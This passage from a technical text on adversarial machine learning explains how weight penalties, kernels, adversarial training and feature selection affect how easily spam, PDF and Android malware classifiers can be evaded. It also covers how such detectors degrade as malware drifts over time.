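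The designer can still limit how much a single change matters in such a model. With the popular Gaussian kernel, the similarity between two items is e^(−γD), where D is their squared distance and γ is a parameter that the designer chooses. If the features are binary, changing one of them raises or lowers D by 1, which divides or multiplies each similarity by e^γ. One change can therefore reduce a similarity by 63% when γ = 1, but by only about 1% when γ = 0.01. But a small γ also makes it harder for the classifier to distinguish items that differ in only a few features, so the designer faces much the same tradeoff as with capped weights.

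Combining many classifiers by a vote is another nonlinear option, and it can help where spreading weight evenly can't. *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted* (Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues, 2019) considers an adversary who can change a limited number of features in each item, but by any amount. As in Lowd and Meek's attack on continuous features, one change is then enough to evade a linear classifier, however even its weights. A designer could instead divide the features into eleven separate groups, train one classifier on each and take a majority vote. If all eleven classifiers flag an item, the attacker has to change at least one feature in each of six groups to evade detection, however large the changes are. But each classifier has only about an eleventh of the evidence, so each group needs enough good features to support a classifier on its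 own.

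## Matching the weights to the changes an attacker can make

Even weights protect a classifier against a *sparse attack*, in which the attacker changes a few features a lot. They can be useless or harmful against a *dense attack*, in which the attacker changes many features a little. Spammers mostly have to attack sparsely, because each altered word makes the message harder to read. Someone disguising an image can use a dense attack, because viewers won't notice a slight change in the brightness of every pixel.

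Suppose a filter has ten features on a continuous scale and flags any item that scores above zero. A typical malicious item measures 1 on the strongest feature and 0.2 on each of the other nine. A concentrated filter, which gives the strongest feature a weight of 1 and ignores the rest, scores this item at 1. An even filter, which gives all ten features a weight of 1, scores it at 2.8. If the attacker can lower one feature by 1.5, the concentrated filter's score falls to −0.5 and the item gets through, but the even filter still scores it at 1.3. If the attacker can instead lower every feature by 0.3, the concentrated filter still scores the item at 0.7, but the even filter's score falls to −0.2. Each weak feature adds 0.2 to the even filter's score but lets the attacker subtract 0.3, so the filter would be safer against this attack without it.

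### The worst drop in the score

When an attacker lowers each feature j by δⱼ, a linear classifier's score falls by the sum of the products wⱼδⱼ. A *norm* is a way of measuring the overall size of a list of numbers, such as these changes. If the attacker's changes can't exceed size ε in some norm, the worst drop is

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \sum_j w_j \delta_j = \varepsilon \, \|w\|_*$$

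where ‖w‖\* is the *dual norm* of the weights, the largest drop that a change of size 1 can cause. What it amounts to depends on the limit the attacker faces:

- With a limit on the total change, the attacker spends all of it on the feature with the largest absolute weight. The dual norm is that largest weight.
- With the same limit on the change to each feature, the attacker moves every feature as far as allowed. The dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights.
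- With a limit on the Euclidean, or straight-line, distance, the attacker moves each feature in proportion to its weight. The dual norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

In *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Russu (2017) derives the bounds for total change and Euclidean distance and recommends penalising the matching quantity during training.

The earlier pair of ten-feature filters shows how much depends on the limit. Both the uneven filter, whose largest weight is 4, and the even filter, whose weights are all 1, give an item with all ten features a score of 5. If the features can take any value, that item gets through once the attacker's change exceeds these sizes:

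| Limit on the attacker | Uneven filter | Even filter | Quantity to keep small in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total change | 1.25 | 5 | Largest absolute weight |
| Euclidean distance | 1.04 | 1.58 | Sum of squared weights |
| Change to each feature | 0.5 | 0.5 | Sum of absolute weights |

Even weights quadruple the total change the attacker needs to make and increase the Euclidean distance by about half. They make no difference when the attacker can lower every feature by the same amount, because each filter's absolute weights add up to 10.

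Keeping the sum of absolute weights small favours using few features, because reaching a given score with the least total weight means relying on the features that separate the classes best and dropping the weak ones. Penalising the largest weight favours using many, since a weak feature adds nothing to the penalty as long as its weight stays below the maximum.

These comparisons make sense only if the features share a common scale. A designer who knows that some features are harder to change than others can include this in the same formula. If the attacker can move feature j by at most εⱼ, the worst drop is the sum of εⱼ|wⱼ|, so training should penalise weight on easily changed features more heavily. Chen and colleagues assumed such an attacker, letting each Twitter feature shift by a share of its range that depended on its cost.

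A limit of 0.3 per feature doesn't work for features that are only present or absent, such as words, so the natural limit is the number of features the spammer can change. Two changes can lower the uneven filter's score by up to 6 and the even filter's by up to 2. Six changes can lower them by up to 9 and 6, and ten can lower both by up to 10. The advantage of even weights therefore shrinks as the number of possible changes grows, and disappears for an attacker who can change everything.

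### From the worst drop to a training penalty

A penalty on the weights is also the usual remedy for overfitting. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that for an SVM the two purposes coincide exactly, under certain conditions. Suppose an adversary can disturb the training items, as long as the sizes of all the disturbances add up to no more than c. Choosing the weights that do best against the worst disturbance is then the same problem as minimising

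$$c\,\|w\|_* + \sum_i \max\left(0,\; 1 - y_i\, g(x_i)\right)$$

on the undisturbed data. Bertsimas and Fertis found the same equivalence independently for linear classifiers.

The proof starts from the theorem's assumption that no linear rule separates the training data perfectly, so any choice of weights misclassifies at least one item. If the adversary uses the whole budget on that item, that item's loss rises by exactly c‖w‖\*. The adversary can't do better by dividing the budget, because an item's loss never rises by more than its score moves in the wrong direction. For example, with a total budget of 0.5, the adversary can add 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the uneven filter's training loss but only 0.5 to the even filter's.

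The ordinary SVM penalty therefore prepares the classifier for changes measured in Euclidean distance. To prepare for an attacker whose total change is limited, the designer should penalise the largest weight instead. The cap on weights in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* serves the same purpose.

The theorem is less helpful for deciding how strong the penalty should be. Its adversary has one budget for the whole training set, but a spammer can alter every email. Xu and colleagues chose the shared budget deliberately, because giving each of m items its own budget of c allows a total disturbance of mc, which they consider far too pessimistic for ordinary noise. For a spam campaign it is realistic. With a budget of ε for each item, the loss becomes

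$$\sum_i \max\left(0,\; 1 - y_i\, g(x_i) + \varepsilon \|w\|_*\right)$$

The penalty is now part of each item's loss, so it has no effect on items that the classifier gets right by a wide enough margin. The norm is the same for a shared budget and for separate budgets, but the best penalty strength can differ considerably.

Like Globerson and Roweis's method, both formulas also protect legitimate items, which is unnecessary. Russu suggests making errors on one class count more than errors on the other, following a result by Katsumata and Takeda. This helped only slightly in Russu's tests of linear classifiers, because it was hard to improve security while keeping the share of legitimate items blocked at 1%.

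Newer theory supports matching the penalty's norm to the attack even when the designer already trains on altered items. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) calculated the errors of linear classifiers trained against worst-case changes with various penalties. Penalising the weights using the norm dual to the attack's could significantly improve both robustness and ordinary accuracy compared with other penalties. When training data were scarce, the choice mattered more as the attacks grew larger. The exact results assume very large datasets, Gaussian features and labels that follow a noisy linear rule. Word counts and app permissions don't look much like this, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

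### Tests on spam, PDF files and digits

Demontis and colleagues compared five SVMs that differed only in their penalty. Three used a single quantity: the sum of squared weights (the ordinary SVM), the largest absolute weight (the *infinity-norm* SVM) or the sum of absolute weights (the *1-norm* SVM). The *elastic-net* SVM combined the sum of absolute weights with the sum of squares. The *octagonal* SVM, which was new, used

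$$(1-\rho)\sum_j |w_j| + \rho \max_j |w_j|$$

where ρ is between 0 and 1. The sum pushes the weights of weak features to exactly zero, which suits devices with little memory, and the maximum keeps the remaining weights even.

For each dataset, the researchers drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious items at random, trained on half of them and attacked the malicious items in the other half. They repeated this five times. The attacker knew every weight and tried to change as few features as possible. Russu's thesis reports the evenness of each classifier and the share of its weights that were exactly zero:

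| Penalty | Spam: evenness | Spam: zero weights | PDF: evenness | PDF: zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight (infinity-norm) | 96% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| Octagonal | 88% | 12% | 29% | 69% |
| Sum of squares (ordinary) | 37% | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Elastic-net | 6% | 67% | 13% | 55% |
| Sum of absolute weights (1-norm) | 4% | 86% | 2% | 91% |

The infinity-norm SVM withstood the sparse attacks best on both datasets, as the rule predicts. The octagonal SVM was somewhat less secure but had more zero weights. The PDF classifier mentioned earlier, which beat the ordinary SVM despite its lower evenness, was an octagonal SVM.

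The experiment shows that the penalty matters, but the comparison isn't neutral, because the researchers tuned each classifier to maximise accuracy plus bonuses for evenness and zero weights. They doubled the evenness bonus for spam, which may be why the octagonal SVM kept so many more features there. Five hundred training items is also very few for a real filter.

On spam and PDF files they ran only sparse attacks. To see what happens under a dense one, they used images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, treating 9 as malicious and 8 as legitimate. The sparse attack could change the grey levels by 2,000 in total, which is about enough to turn eight pixels from black to white. The dense attack could move the image by a Euclidean distance of 250, or about nine grey levels per pixel if spread equally. Russu's thesis gives the scores for one altered 9, where a negative score means that the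 attack succeeded:

| SVM | After the sparse attack | After the dense attack |
|---|---|---|
| Infinity-norm | 1.1 | −0.84 |
| Octagonal | 0.032 | −0.11 |
| Ordinary | −0.19 | 0.24 |
| Elastic-net | −0.68 | 1.8 |
| 1-norm | −4.2 | −0.083 |

The infinity-norm SVM, the safest choice for spam, failed against a dense attack that the ordinary SVM withstood. None of the five classifiers withstood both attacks. These results come from a single image, and only the signs of the classifiers' scores can be compared, since each classifier has its own scale. But Russu also tested the ordinary and infinity-norm SVMs on many digits and found the same reversal, with each clearly more secure against the attack that matched its penalty.

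The 1-norm SVM did badly throughout, but it never faced the attacker it suits. Neither attack limited the change to each pixel separately.

### Choosing a kernel

The penalty is less useful for an SVM with a kernel. Xu and colleagues extended their theorem to kernels, but the disturbances then apply to the transformed features that the kernel implicitly computes, whereas an attacker changes the original features. Russu points out that a sparse attack on the original features can become a dense attack on the transformed ones.

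Russu therefore recommends matching the kernel to the attack. The *Laplacian* kernel replaces the Gaussian kernel's squared distance with the total change:

$$k(x, z) = e^{-\gamma \sum_j |x_j - z_j|}$$

An item identical to a training item has a similarity of 1 to it. With γ = 0.1, changing one feature by 3 lowers the Gaussian similarity by 59% and the Laplacian similarity by 26%. If the attacker spreads the same total change over nine features, changing each by 1/3, the Gaussian similarity falls by only 10%, while the Laplacian similarity still falls by 26%. The Laplacian kernel therefore removes the advantage that concentrating the change has under the Gaussian kernel, where spread-out changes have little effect.

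This is good intuition but not a guarantee. Russu's derivation applies the triangle inequality to squared distances, which don't satisfy it in general. It also treats every training item as pushing the score towards "malicious", although legitimate items push it the other way. The kernel experiment in the thesis, on PDF files under sparse attack, compares three versions of the Laplacian SVM only with one another, so it can't show that the Laplacian kernel beats the Gaussian one. In that experiment, unequal error costs made the Laplacian SVM more secure and helped more than using a different γ for each class.

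The two kernels are identical when every feature is either present or absent. Any two examples then differ by 0 or 1 on each feature, and squaring those numbers doesn't change them.

### Why adversarial training concentrates weight

*Adversarial training* aims to make evasion harder by training a model on items altered in the most damaging way within limits the designer sets. Chalasani, Sadagopan and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Learning and Explainability in Structured Datasets*, trained logistic regression models while an imaginary attacker moved every feature by up to ε. Rather than spreading out, most of the weight ended up on far fewer features than in ordinary training.

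The dual norm explains why. An attacker with a limit on each feature can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so each training item's loss becomes

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-y\,g(x)\, +\, \varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|}\right)$$

Chalasani and colleagues analysed how training changes the weights in a simplified model where each feature independently agrees or disagrees with the label. A feature's weight shrinks towards zero on average if its correlation with the label is weaker than ε, and can grow if the correlation is sufficiently stronger than ε. The nine weak features in the ten-feature example were harmful for much the same reason, since the attacker could move each by more than it contributed.

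They tested this on nine advertising campaigns, predicting whether someone who saw an advert would later take an action such as making a purchase. The datasets had up to 50 million records and around 400,000 features, most of which marked one value of a category, such as a particular website. To measure how evenly the weights were spread, they divided the sum of the absolute weights by the largest one, which gives the evenness multiplied by the number of features. This ratio fell in all nine campaigns, in one case from 221 to 21. The accuracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, never dropped by more than 0.01 and rose in four campaigns.

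A plain penalty on the sum of absolute weights didn't shrink as many weights as adversarial training did. In the campaign just mentioned, adversarial training left about 0.5% of the weights at 1% or more of the largest weight. The plain penalty left 5%, and strengthening it further reduced accuracy. Chalasani and colleagues leave the reason open, but the position of the penalty probably matters. A plain penalty sits outside the loss and pushes each weight toward zero with constant force, while the pull from the data fades as the model fits better. Adversarial training puts the penalty inside the loss, so both forces fade together and the weights on weak features keep shrinking.

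*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) extends the explanation to neural networks with one hidden layer. In place of fixed weights, it uses the network's *gradient* at each item, which measures how strongly the output responds to each feature there. The paper proves that, as the data and the network grow and the allowed change shrinks, a close relative of adversarial training selects an accurate classifier that keeps a combination of its complexity and the average dual norm of its gradients small. When the attack is limited on each feature separately, that norm is the sum of the absolute gradient components, which favours responding to few features. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights, and the result is a penalty of the elastic-net type. The theorem allows any norm for the attack, so training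 against a limit on total change would instead favour networks whose largest response to any one feature is small.

These findings are compatible with the case for even weights because they concern an attacker who can nudge every feature, while even weights are meant for one who can make only a few changes. Useful features can also keep equal weights under adversarial training. In one of Chalasani and colleagues' artificial datasets, eight identical features predicted the label and eight others were random. Ordinary training gave the random features almost as much total weight as the useful ones. Adversarial training reduced the random features' weights almost to zero and left the useful features with equal weights.

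Adversarial training for image recognition normally limits how much each feature can change. A developer who uses the same limit to train a spam filter may concentrate the weight on a few words that spammers can disguise. Chalasani and colleagues wanted models that were easier to explain and didn't test whether theirs were easier to evade with a few large changes, but the dual norm gives reason to expect that they were.

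### Choosing a penalty when the attack is uncertain

A designer often can't say in advance whether attacks will be sparse or dense. The following procedure narrows the choice.

1. Put the features on a common scale and list the changes that each plausible attacker could make to a working item. For features that are only present or absent, count changes.
2. Estimate the size and shape of those changes. Xu and colleagues suggest splitting the training data in half, treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and choosing the norm that fits the differences. This measures ordinary variation, so for attacks it is better to compare early versions of a spam campaign or malware family with later ones.
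3. If one type of attack clearly dominates, use its dual norm. Demontis and colleagues recommend the infinity-norm SVM for sparse attacks, or the octagonal one if the classifier also has to be small. For dense attacks they consider the ordinary SVM a good compromise, with the elastic-net SVM as the smaller alternative.
4. If an attacker could combine both, use a mixed penalty. The octagonal penalty is exactly the worst drop, up to a constant factor, for an attacker who can move every feature a little and also has a budget for larger changes. Someone who can lower every feature by 0.2 and then lower features by a further 0.5 in total takes 2 + 2 = 4 points off the uneven filter's score and 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 off the even filter's. The matching value of ρ is the extra budget divided by the sum of the two limits, here 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.
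5. If the type of attack is still unclear, train one classifier with each remaining penalty and set all their thresholds to block the same share of legitimate items. Run every plausible attack against every classifier, and choose the one that detects the most under the attack that hurts it most. A designer with good evidence that one attack is much more common can weight the results accordingly.

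## Setting complexity without overfitting

After choosing a penalty, a designer still has to decide how strong to make it and how many features to keep. Adding features risks overfitting, while evening out the weights of existing ones is more likely to cause *underfitting*, where the rule is too restricted to capture real differences between malicious and harmless items.

A cap on the weights only removes classifiers from the hypothesis space, so it can't make a closer fit possible and may rule out the closest one.

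### What weak features cost

The uneven ten-feature filter from the earlier comparison gives its last two features no weight, while the even filter gives every feature a weight of 1. Suppose those two features are useless because each occurs at random in half of harmless items and half of malicious ones. They then add an average of 1 to a harmless item's score under the even filter.

The designer can cancel the average effect by lowering the bias from −5 to −6, but the variation remains. A quarter of items contain neither feature, half contain one and a quarter contain both. After the correction, a quarter of harmless items still score one point too high and a quarter of malicious items still score one point too low.

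Features that carry some information can also do damage if they get too much weight. Suppose a filter has ten strong features, each present in 80% of malicious items and 20% of harmless ones, and 100 weak features, each present in 55% of malicious items and 45% of harmless ones. If the features are independent within each class, a reasonable measure of how well the weights separate the classes is

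$$\text{separation} = \frac{\sum_j w_j \Delta_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2 \, v_j}}$$

Here Δⱼ is the difference between the feature's frequencies in the two classes, and vⱼ is its variance within a class. The numerator is the gap between the average malicious and harmless scores, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the scores around those averages. The table compares four choices of weights. Its last column uses the bound from the Sec-SVM derivation, which is the score divided by the largest weight, for an average malicious item and a threshold halfway between the classes.

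| Weights | Separation | Lower bound on changes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten strong features only, equal weights | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| All 110 features, weights that separate best | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| All 110, strong features weighted three times as much as weak ones | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| All 110, equal weights | 3.1 | 8.0 |

The best weights give each strong feature about nine times as much weight as each weak one. Making all the weights equal more than doubles the bound on the attacker's changes, but reduces the separation by 40%. Limiting the ratio to three to one reduces the separation much less and raises the bound by about one change. This calculation used the true frequencies and no training data, so the lost separation in the last two rows is due to underfitting.

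### Why more features need more data

Overfitting arises when the designer has to estimate from examples which features are useful. Suppose a training set has 50 malicious and 50 harmless items, and 10,000 worthless features each occur in half of all items. By chance, a worthless feature's frequency will typically differ between the two classes by about ten percentage points, as much as the real difference for the weak features above. A few dozen will differ by 30 points or more. With 5,000 items in each class, the typical chance difference falls to one point, and the weak but real features are easy to distinguish from the worthless ones.

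A larger hypothesis space has the same effect even if the designer measures nothing new. Ten thousand features form about 50 million pairs, so a method that can weight each pair separately has to estimate 5,000 times as many weights from the same examples. Anagram had this problem with its longest byte sequences, which is why its false alarms rose again when the sequences were longer than five or six bytes.

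How much a classifier relies on chance differences in its training data depends on how training penalizes its weights. If the penalty applies only to the largest weight, the classifier can use thousands of accidental correlations without increasing the penalty, as long as none of their weights exceeds the largest. A penalty on the sum of squares increases with the size of every weight. Sec-SVM keeps this penalty and adds a cap on each weight. The cap alone would be a weak safeguard against overfitting, since a limit of 0.5 on each of 10,000 weights still allows a total absolute weight of 5,000.

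The Drebin experiments in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* fit this account. Changing C, which sets how much training errors count relative to the sum of squared weights, made little difference to accuracy except at high values, which caused all the SVMs to overfit. Overfitting thus came from weakening the penalty on squared weights, whether or not the weights were capped. Sec-SVM's slightly lower detection rate when there was no attack looks more like underfitting.

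A designer can tell underfitting from overfitting by comparing errors on the training items with errors on items held back from training. If both are high, the cap is too tight or the features are too poor. If the classifier does well on the training items and badly on the held-back items, it needs more data, fewer features or a stronger penalty on all the weights.

### The security cost of dropping features

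Using fewer features is a standard way to reduce overfitting, but it also means an attacker has to change fewer of them. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* says that a model should be concise to avoid overfitting, but that a concise model often depends on a few features that an attacker can modify. Even in the paper's random forest of 100 trees, nine of the 57 SpamBase features appeared in at least 80% of the trees, and 22 appeared in at least half.

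*Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) studies an attack that makes the problem worse. A spammer can often replace one feature with another that serves the same purpose, such as "money" with "cash" or "clearance" with "claerance". A feature selection method may drop "cash" because "money" already identifies most of the same spam. The spammer can then write "cash" instead of "money", and the filter has no feature for the new word.

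The usual way of counting changes overstates how hard it is for a spammer to swap one word for another. If the filter tracks both "money" and "cash", Lowd and Meek's formula counts replacing the first with the second as two changes, a removal and an addition. Li and Vorobeychik instead group interchangeable features into *equivalence classes* and count a swap within a class as no change. This slightly understates the attacker's difficulty, since a misspelled word may put readers off, but it is closer to the truth for synonyms.

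To measure the effect of feature reduction, they ranked features by how much their frequency differed between the two classes. They then trained naive Bayes, a linear SVM, an SVM with a Gaussian kernel and a neural network on the top few features, and then on more and more of them.

| Dataset | Training items per run | Features available | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email | 3,172 | 3,000 | 5 to 1,000 |
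| Ling-spam email | 1,158 | 1,000 | 5 to 500 |
| Internet advertisements | 476 | 200 | 5 to 200 |

Without an attacker, the error typically fell to a minimum as the number of features grew, and practitioners would ordinarily stop adding features near that point. When a simulated attacker modified the malicious items, the best number of features tended to be higher. Evasion could account for most of the remaining error when much of the traffic was malicious. Larger equivalence classes, which allowed two, three or four letters of a word to change, made the attack more powerful.

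A designer who picks the number of features by ordinary cross-validation will tend to pick too few. *Cross-validation* means splitting the training data into parts, holding back each part in turn to test a classifier trained on the rest, and averaging the results. It estimates errors on new items from the same source, but not the errors that an attacker will cause.

One way to reduce the number of features without opening this gap is to replace each equivalence class with a single feature that records whether any of its members is present. The filter then has fewer weights to learn, and swapping "money" for "cash" doesn't affect its output. In Li and Vorobeychik's tests, this method often did significantly better on the Enron emails than two earlier methods designed to resist evasion. It did relatively poorly on Ling-spam, although the ordinary SVM already had a fairly low error there. Grouping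 can also discard information. For instance, a filter that groups words differing by one letter can't distinguish "free" from "tree".

### Training a sparse classifier against evasion

Li and Vorobeychik's main proposal leaves the choice of features to the training algorithm, but makes the algorithm take the attacker's response into account. It minimises

$$\alpha \sum_{\text{legitimate}} \ell(-g(x)) \;+\; (1-\alpha) \sum_{\text{malicious}} \ell\big(g(F(x; w))\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

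Here ℓ is the hinge loss, g is the score, and α sets how much errors on legitimate items count. F(x; w) is the version of malicious item x that its sender would submit against a classifier with weights w. If evading the classifier would cost more than the sender's budget, F(x; w) is the original item. The last term favours few features.

Since the attacks depend on the weights and the weights depend on the attacks, the algorithm alternates between them:

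1. Group the malicious training items into about 100 clusters and treat the average of each cluster as one attacker.
2. Start with a random list of possible attacks.
3. Find the weights that do best if each attacker picks the cheapest attack on the list that gets past the filter.
4. Run a version of Lowd and Meek's search against these weights, and add any new attacks it finds to the list.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list stops growing.

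The resulting classifiers did significantly better under attack than the alternatives on all three datasets. They also used more features when the attacker had more queries. A penalty that favours few features is therefore compatible with security if the loss includes the attack, because the algorithm keeps a redundant feature when dropping it would let an attacker evade the classifier.

*Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) added a comparison with an SVM that penalises the largest weight, the penalty that follows from the dual norm for this kind of attack. The game-based classifier again did significantly better, but it had been trained against the same attacker model used in the test, while the SVM had only a general penalty. The game-based method scales to only dozens of features. A simpler variant, which repeatedly adds successful evasions to the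 training data, performed nearly as well and scaled to thousands.

### Selecting features for accuracy and security

A designer who has to reduce the number of features, perhaps to save computing time, can include security in the selection. In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues choose the set of features θ that maximises

$$G(\theta) + \lambda S(\theta)$$

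where G is the accuracy of a classifier trained on those features and S is its hardness of evasion, the average number of changes needed to get a malicious item accepted. They divide S by its largest value among the current candidates so that λ has a similar meaning for small and large sets.

The search starts with no features. At each step it tries adding each remaining feature, trains a classifier on each candidate set, simulates attacks on it, and keeps the feature with the best total. Choosing 100 features out of 500 means comparing about 45,000 candidate sets, so with five-fold cross-validation the designer has to train and attack about 225,000 classifiers. The search can also start with all the features and remove one at a time.

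The researchers tested the method on spam with a linear SVM. They first used ordinary feature selection to reduce more than 20,000 words to 500, without much loss of accuracy. They then ran five rounds, each time training on 2,500 emails and testing on another 2,500. To set λ, they tried 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. They set the threshold to block 1% of legitimate mail and allowed the share of spam caught without an attack to fall by at most one percentage point. The highest value that met this limit was 0.5.

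With sets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, filters using ordinary and security-aware word selection caught similar shares of unmodified spam. Under attack, the security-aware filter always did significantly better, whether the attacker knew the classifier or had only a substitute trained on 500 emails. But an attacker who had a substitute, knew the selected words and could change 20 of them still got past the security-aware filter almost every time.

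A similar test on PDF files used λ = 0.9, an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, and counts of 114 keywords that the attacker could only increase. Security-aware selection usually did better here too, but the results varied more, and few of the differences were statistically significant against an attacker who knew the classifier. The method mostly kept keywords that were more common in malicious files, probably because an attacker who can only add keywords can easily imitate a high count but can't lower one. A designer could also favor such keywords without simulating any attacks.

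Since the hardness of evasion is slow to compute, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the evenness of the weights could be used in its place. They trained 200 linear classifiers on 200 emails each and found almost no correlation between evenness and hardness of evasion. This is a good reason not to use evenness as a target, but it is weaker evidence that even weights don't make evasion harder. Classifiers trained in similar ways may differ little in evenness, so other differences between them could easily hide its effect. The classifiers in the Drebin comparison differed much more in how evenly they spread their weight.

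### Tuning for accuracy and security together

The same idea works for choosing a cap. For Sec-SVM, the researchers chose the settings μ that maximise

$$A(\mu) + \lambda S(\mu), \qquad S(\mu) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} A_m(\mu)$$

A is the share of malware caught without an attack, with the threshold set to block 1% of harmless apps. Aₘ is the share caught when a fully informed attacker can change up to m features of each malicious app, so S is the average detection rate over attacks of increasing strength. The procedure was as follows:

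1. List the candidate limits. For Sec-SVM, the upper limit could be 0.1, 0.5 or 1 and the lower limit −0.1, −0.5 or −1, which makes nine combinations.
2. Divide the training data into five parts. For each combination, train on four parts and test on the fifth, rotating until each part has served as the test.
3. Record the detection rate on the unmodified test apps, then attack the malicious ones with one change, two changes and so on up to M, recording the rate each time.
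4. Average over the five parts and choose the combination with the highest A + λS.

The search takes only 45 rounds of training because the researchers fixed C at 1. They set λ to 0.01 to avoid sacrificing ordinary detection unnecessarily.

With λ = 0.01, security has little effect on the choice unless two classifiers are almost equally good at ordinary detection. Suppose one classifier catches 96% of unmodified malware and an average of 30% under attack, while another catches 95% and 60%. The totals are 0.963 and 0.956, so the first scores higher, because the second's 30-point advantage under attack is worth only 0.3 points of ordinary detection. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 0.99 and 1.01, and the second scores higher.

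A difference of 0.3 points is also hard to measure. Each Drebin training set had roughly 1,300 malicious apps, so a detection rate of about 95% has a standard error of around 0.6 points. Testing every candidate on the same apps makes the comparison more precise than this suggests, but when two candidates score close together, the difference may still be due to chance.

A designer may find it easier to set λ as Zhang and colleagues did. They decided how much ordinary detection to give up, then chose the most secure classifier within that limit. With a limit of one point, a designer would choose the second classifier in the example. This rule also requires the people who run the filter to state how much lost detection they will tolerate, which is not clear from a value of λ.

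The choice of M also matters, because a detector that stays accurate for ten changes and then fails looks excellent if M is 10 but mediocre if M is 50. The designer should set M to the number of changes a real attacker could plausibly make to a working item, and should test the chosen classifier on data not used for tuning.

### Robust training and the need for data

Training a classifier to withstand altered items can require more data than training it to recognise unaltered ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for a simple case in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). In their model, the features follow Gaussian distributions, and a single example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier. If an attacker can change every feature slightly, the number of examples needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. Because this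 attack changes every feature, the result doesn't apply directly to a spammer who changes a few words.

Neural networks that undergo adversarial training also show *robust overfitting*. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) describes it in experiments on images. Partway through training, the networks' errors on altered test images began to rise, while those on altered training images kept falling. Stopping training at the best point recovered much of the lost robustness. A designer who trains this way should set some items aside, attack them at regular intervals during training and save the version of the network that withstands the attacks best. Accuracy on unaltered items may not reveal the problem.

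### How bounded detectors age

Even a well-tuned detector deteriorates as software and malware change, a process called *drift*. Relying on many features might slow this deterioration, because the detector loses less when any one feature becomes obsolete, or speed it up, because the detector depends on more features that can change.

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured this on 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malicious. They trained seven kinds of detector on apps from 2021 or 2022 and tested them on later ones. Drift was severe. Detectors trained on 2021 apps missed an average of 36% of other malware from that year, 64% from 2022, 87% from 2023 and 95% from 2024.

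The table shows F1 scores for three of the detectors. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of flagged apps that are malicious, and a perfect score is 100. Sec-SVM's weights had to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. The adversarially trained versions went through 15 rounds in which the researchers attacked the detector and added the successful evasions to its training data.

| Detector | First month | Average over the whole test period |
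|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 81.7 | 25.8 |
| Ordinary SVM, adversarially trained | 73.7 | 25.0 |
| Sec-SVM | 78.7 | 24.7 |
| Sec-SVM, adversarially trained | 60.8 | 32.2 |
| Random forest | 83.3 | 23.5 |
| Random forest, adversarially trained | 81.8 | 31.8 |

The cap alone didn't slow ageing. Sec-SVM started three points behind the ordinary SVM and was about one point behind on average, a difference small enough to be chance. Adding adversarial training lowered Sec-SVM's score by 18 points in the first month but raised its average over the whole period. Adversarial training also raised the long-run average for three of the other six detectors, though not for the ordinary SVM. McFadden and colleagues suggest that training on altered malware helps detectors to generalise as real malware changes.

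Labelling 400 new apps a month and retraining on them raised the average across all seven detectors from 26.7 to 49.8, while adversarial training alone raised it to 29.5. All of these averages are poor, and the monthly updates barely reduced the success of attacks. McFadden and colleagues conclude that robustness and adaptation to drift are "largely orthogonal". According to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), nobody had previously tested the robustness of a malware detector that adapts by realigning its features between older and newer malware.

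Capping only the weights that are likely to cause trouble may work better than capping all of them. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, score each feature of a linear detector by

$$\delta_j = w_j \, m_j$$

where mⱼ is the monthly change in how often the feature occurs in malware. A negative δⱼ means that the feature is dragging down malware's average score. For example, the address of Google's home page had a weight of −0.437, because it was typical of harmless apps, and its frequency in malware was rising by 4.9 percentage points a month. It was therefore lowering the average malware score by 0.021 a month. A cap of 0.2 on the weight would reduce this to 0.010.

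About 100 of the detector's 465,608 features caused most of the decline. Malware authors had begun to include some features typical of harmless apps and to drop others typical of malware. Drift of this kind looks much like slow evasion, so a defence against one could plausibly help with the other.

Angioni and colleagues trained on apps from 2014, capped those 100 weights and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. The ordinary SVM caught 76.4% of malware at first, fell to 28.8% by month 16 and recovered to 45.3% by month 21. The detector with a cap of 0.2 started below 70% and mostly stayed between 50% and 60%, before dropping to 35.8% in month 22. The one with a cap of 0.8 declined from 69.4% to 43.2% over the same period. The ordinary SVM was better at first and worse from about the tenth month across thresholds that flagged up to 5% of harmless apps.

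The caps may not explain all of the difference between the capped detectors and the ordinary SVM. Of 20 unstable features the paper lists, only two had weights above 0.8 in the ordinary SVM, so the looser cap should have changed little, yet the initial detection rate fell by seven points. The researchers also trained the capped detectors without the usual penalty on squared weights, which could explain part of the difference. They set the caps and the number of capped features by hand and tested only linear detectors.

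The method also relies on past trends continuing. *TIF* (2025), a later paper on Android drift, notes that the method assumes each feature's importance changes in only one direction over time. If malware authors return to an old technique, the detector will have given up a useful feature, so a designer would need to recompute the list as new labelled apps arrive.

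## Checking how easily the training data can be poisoned

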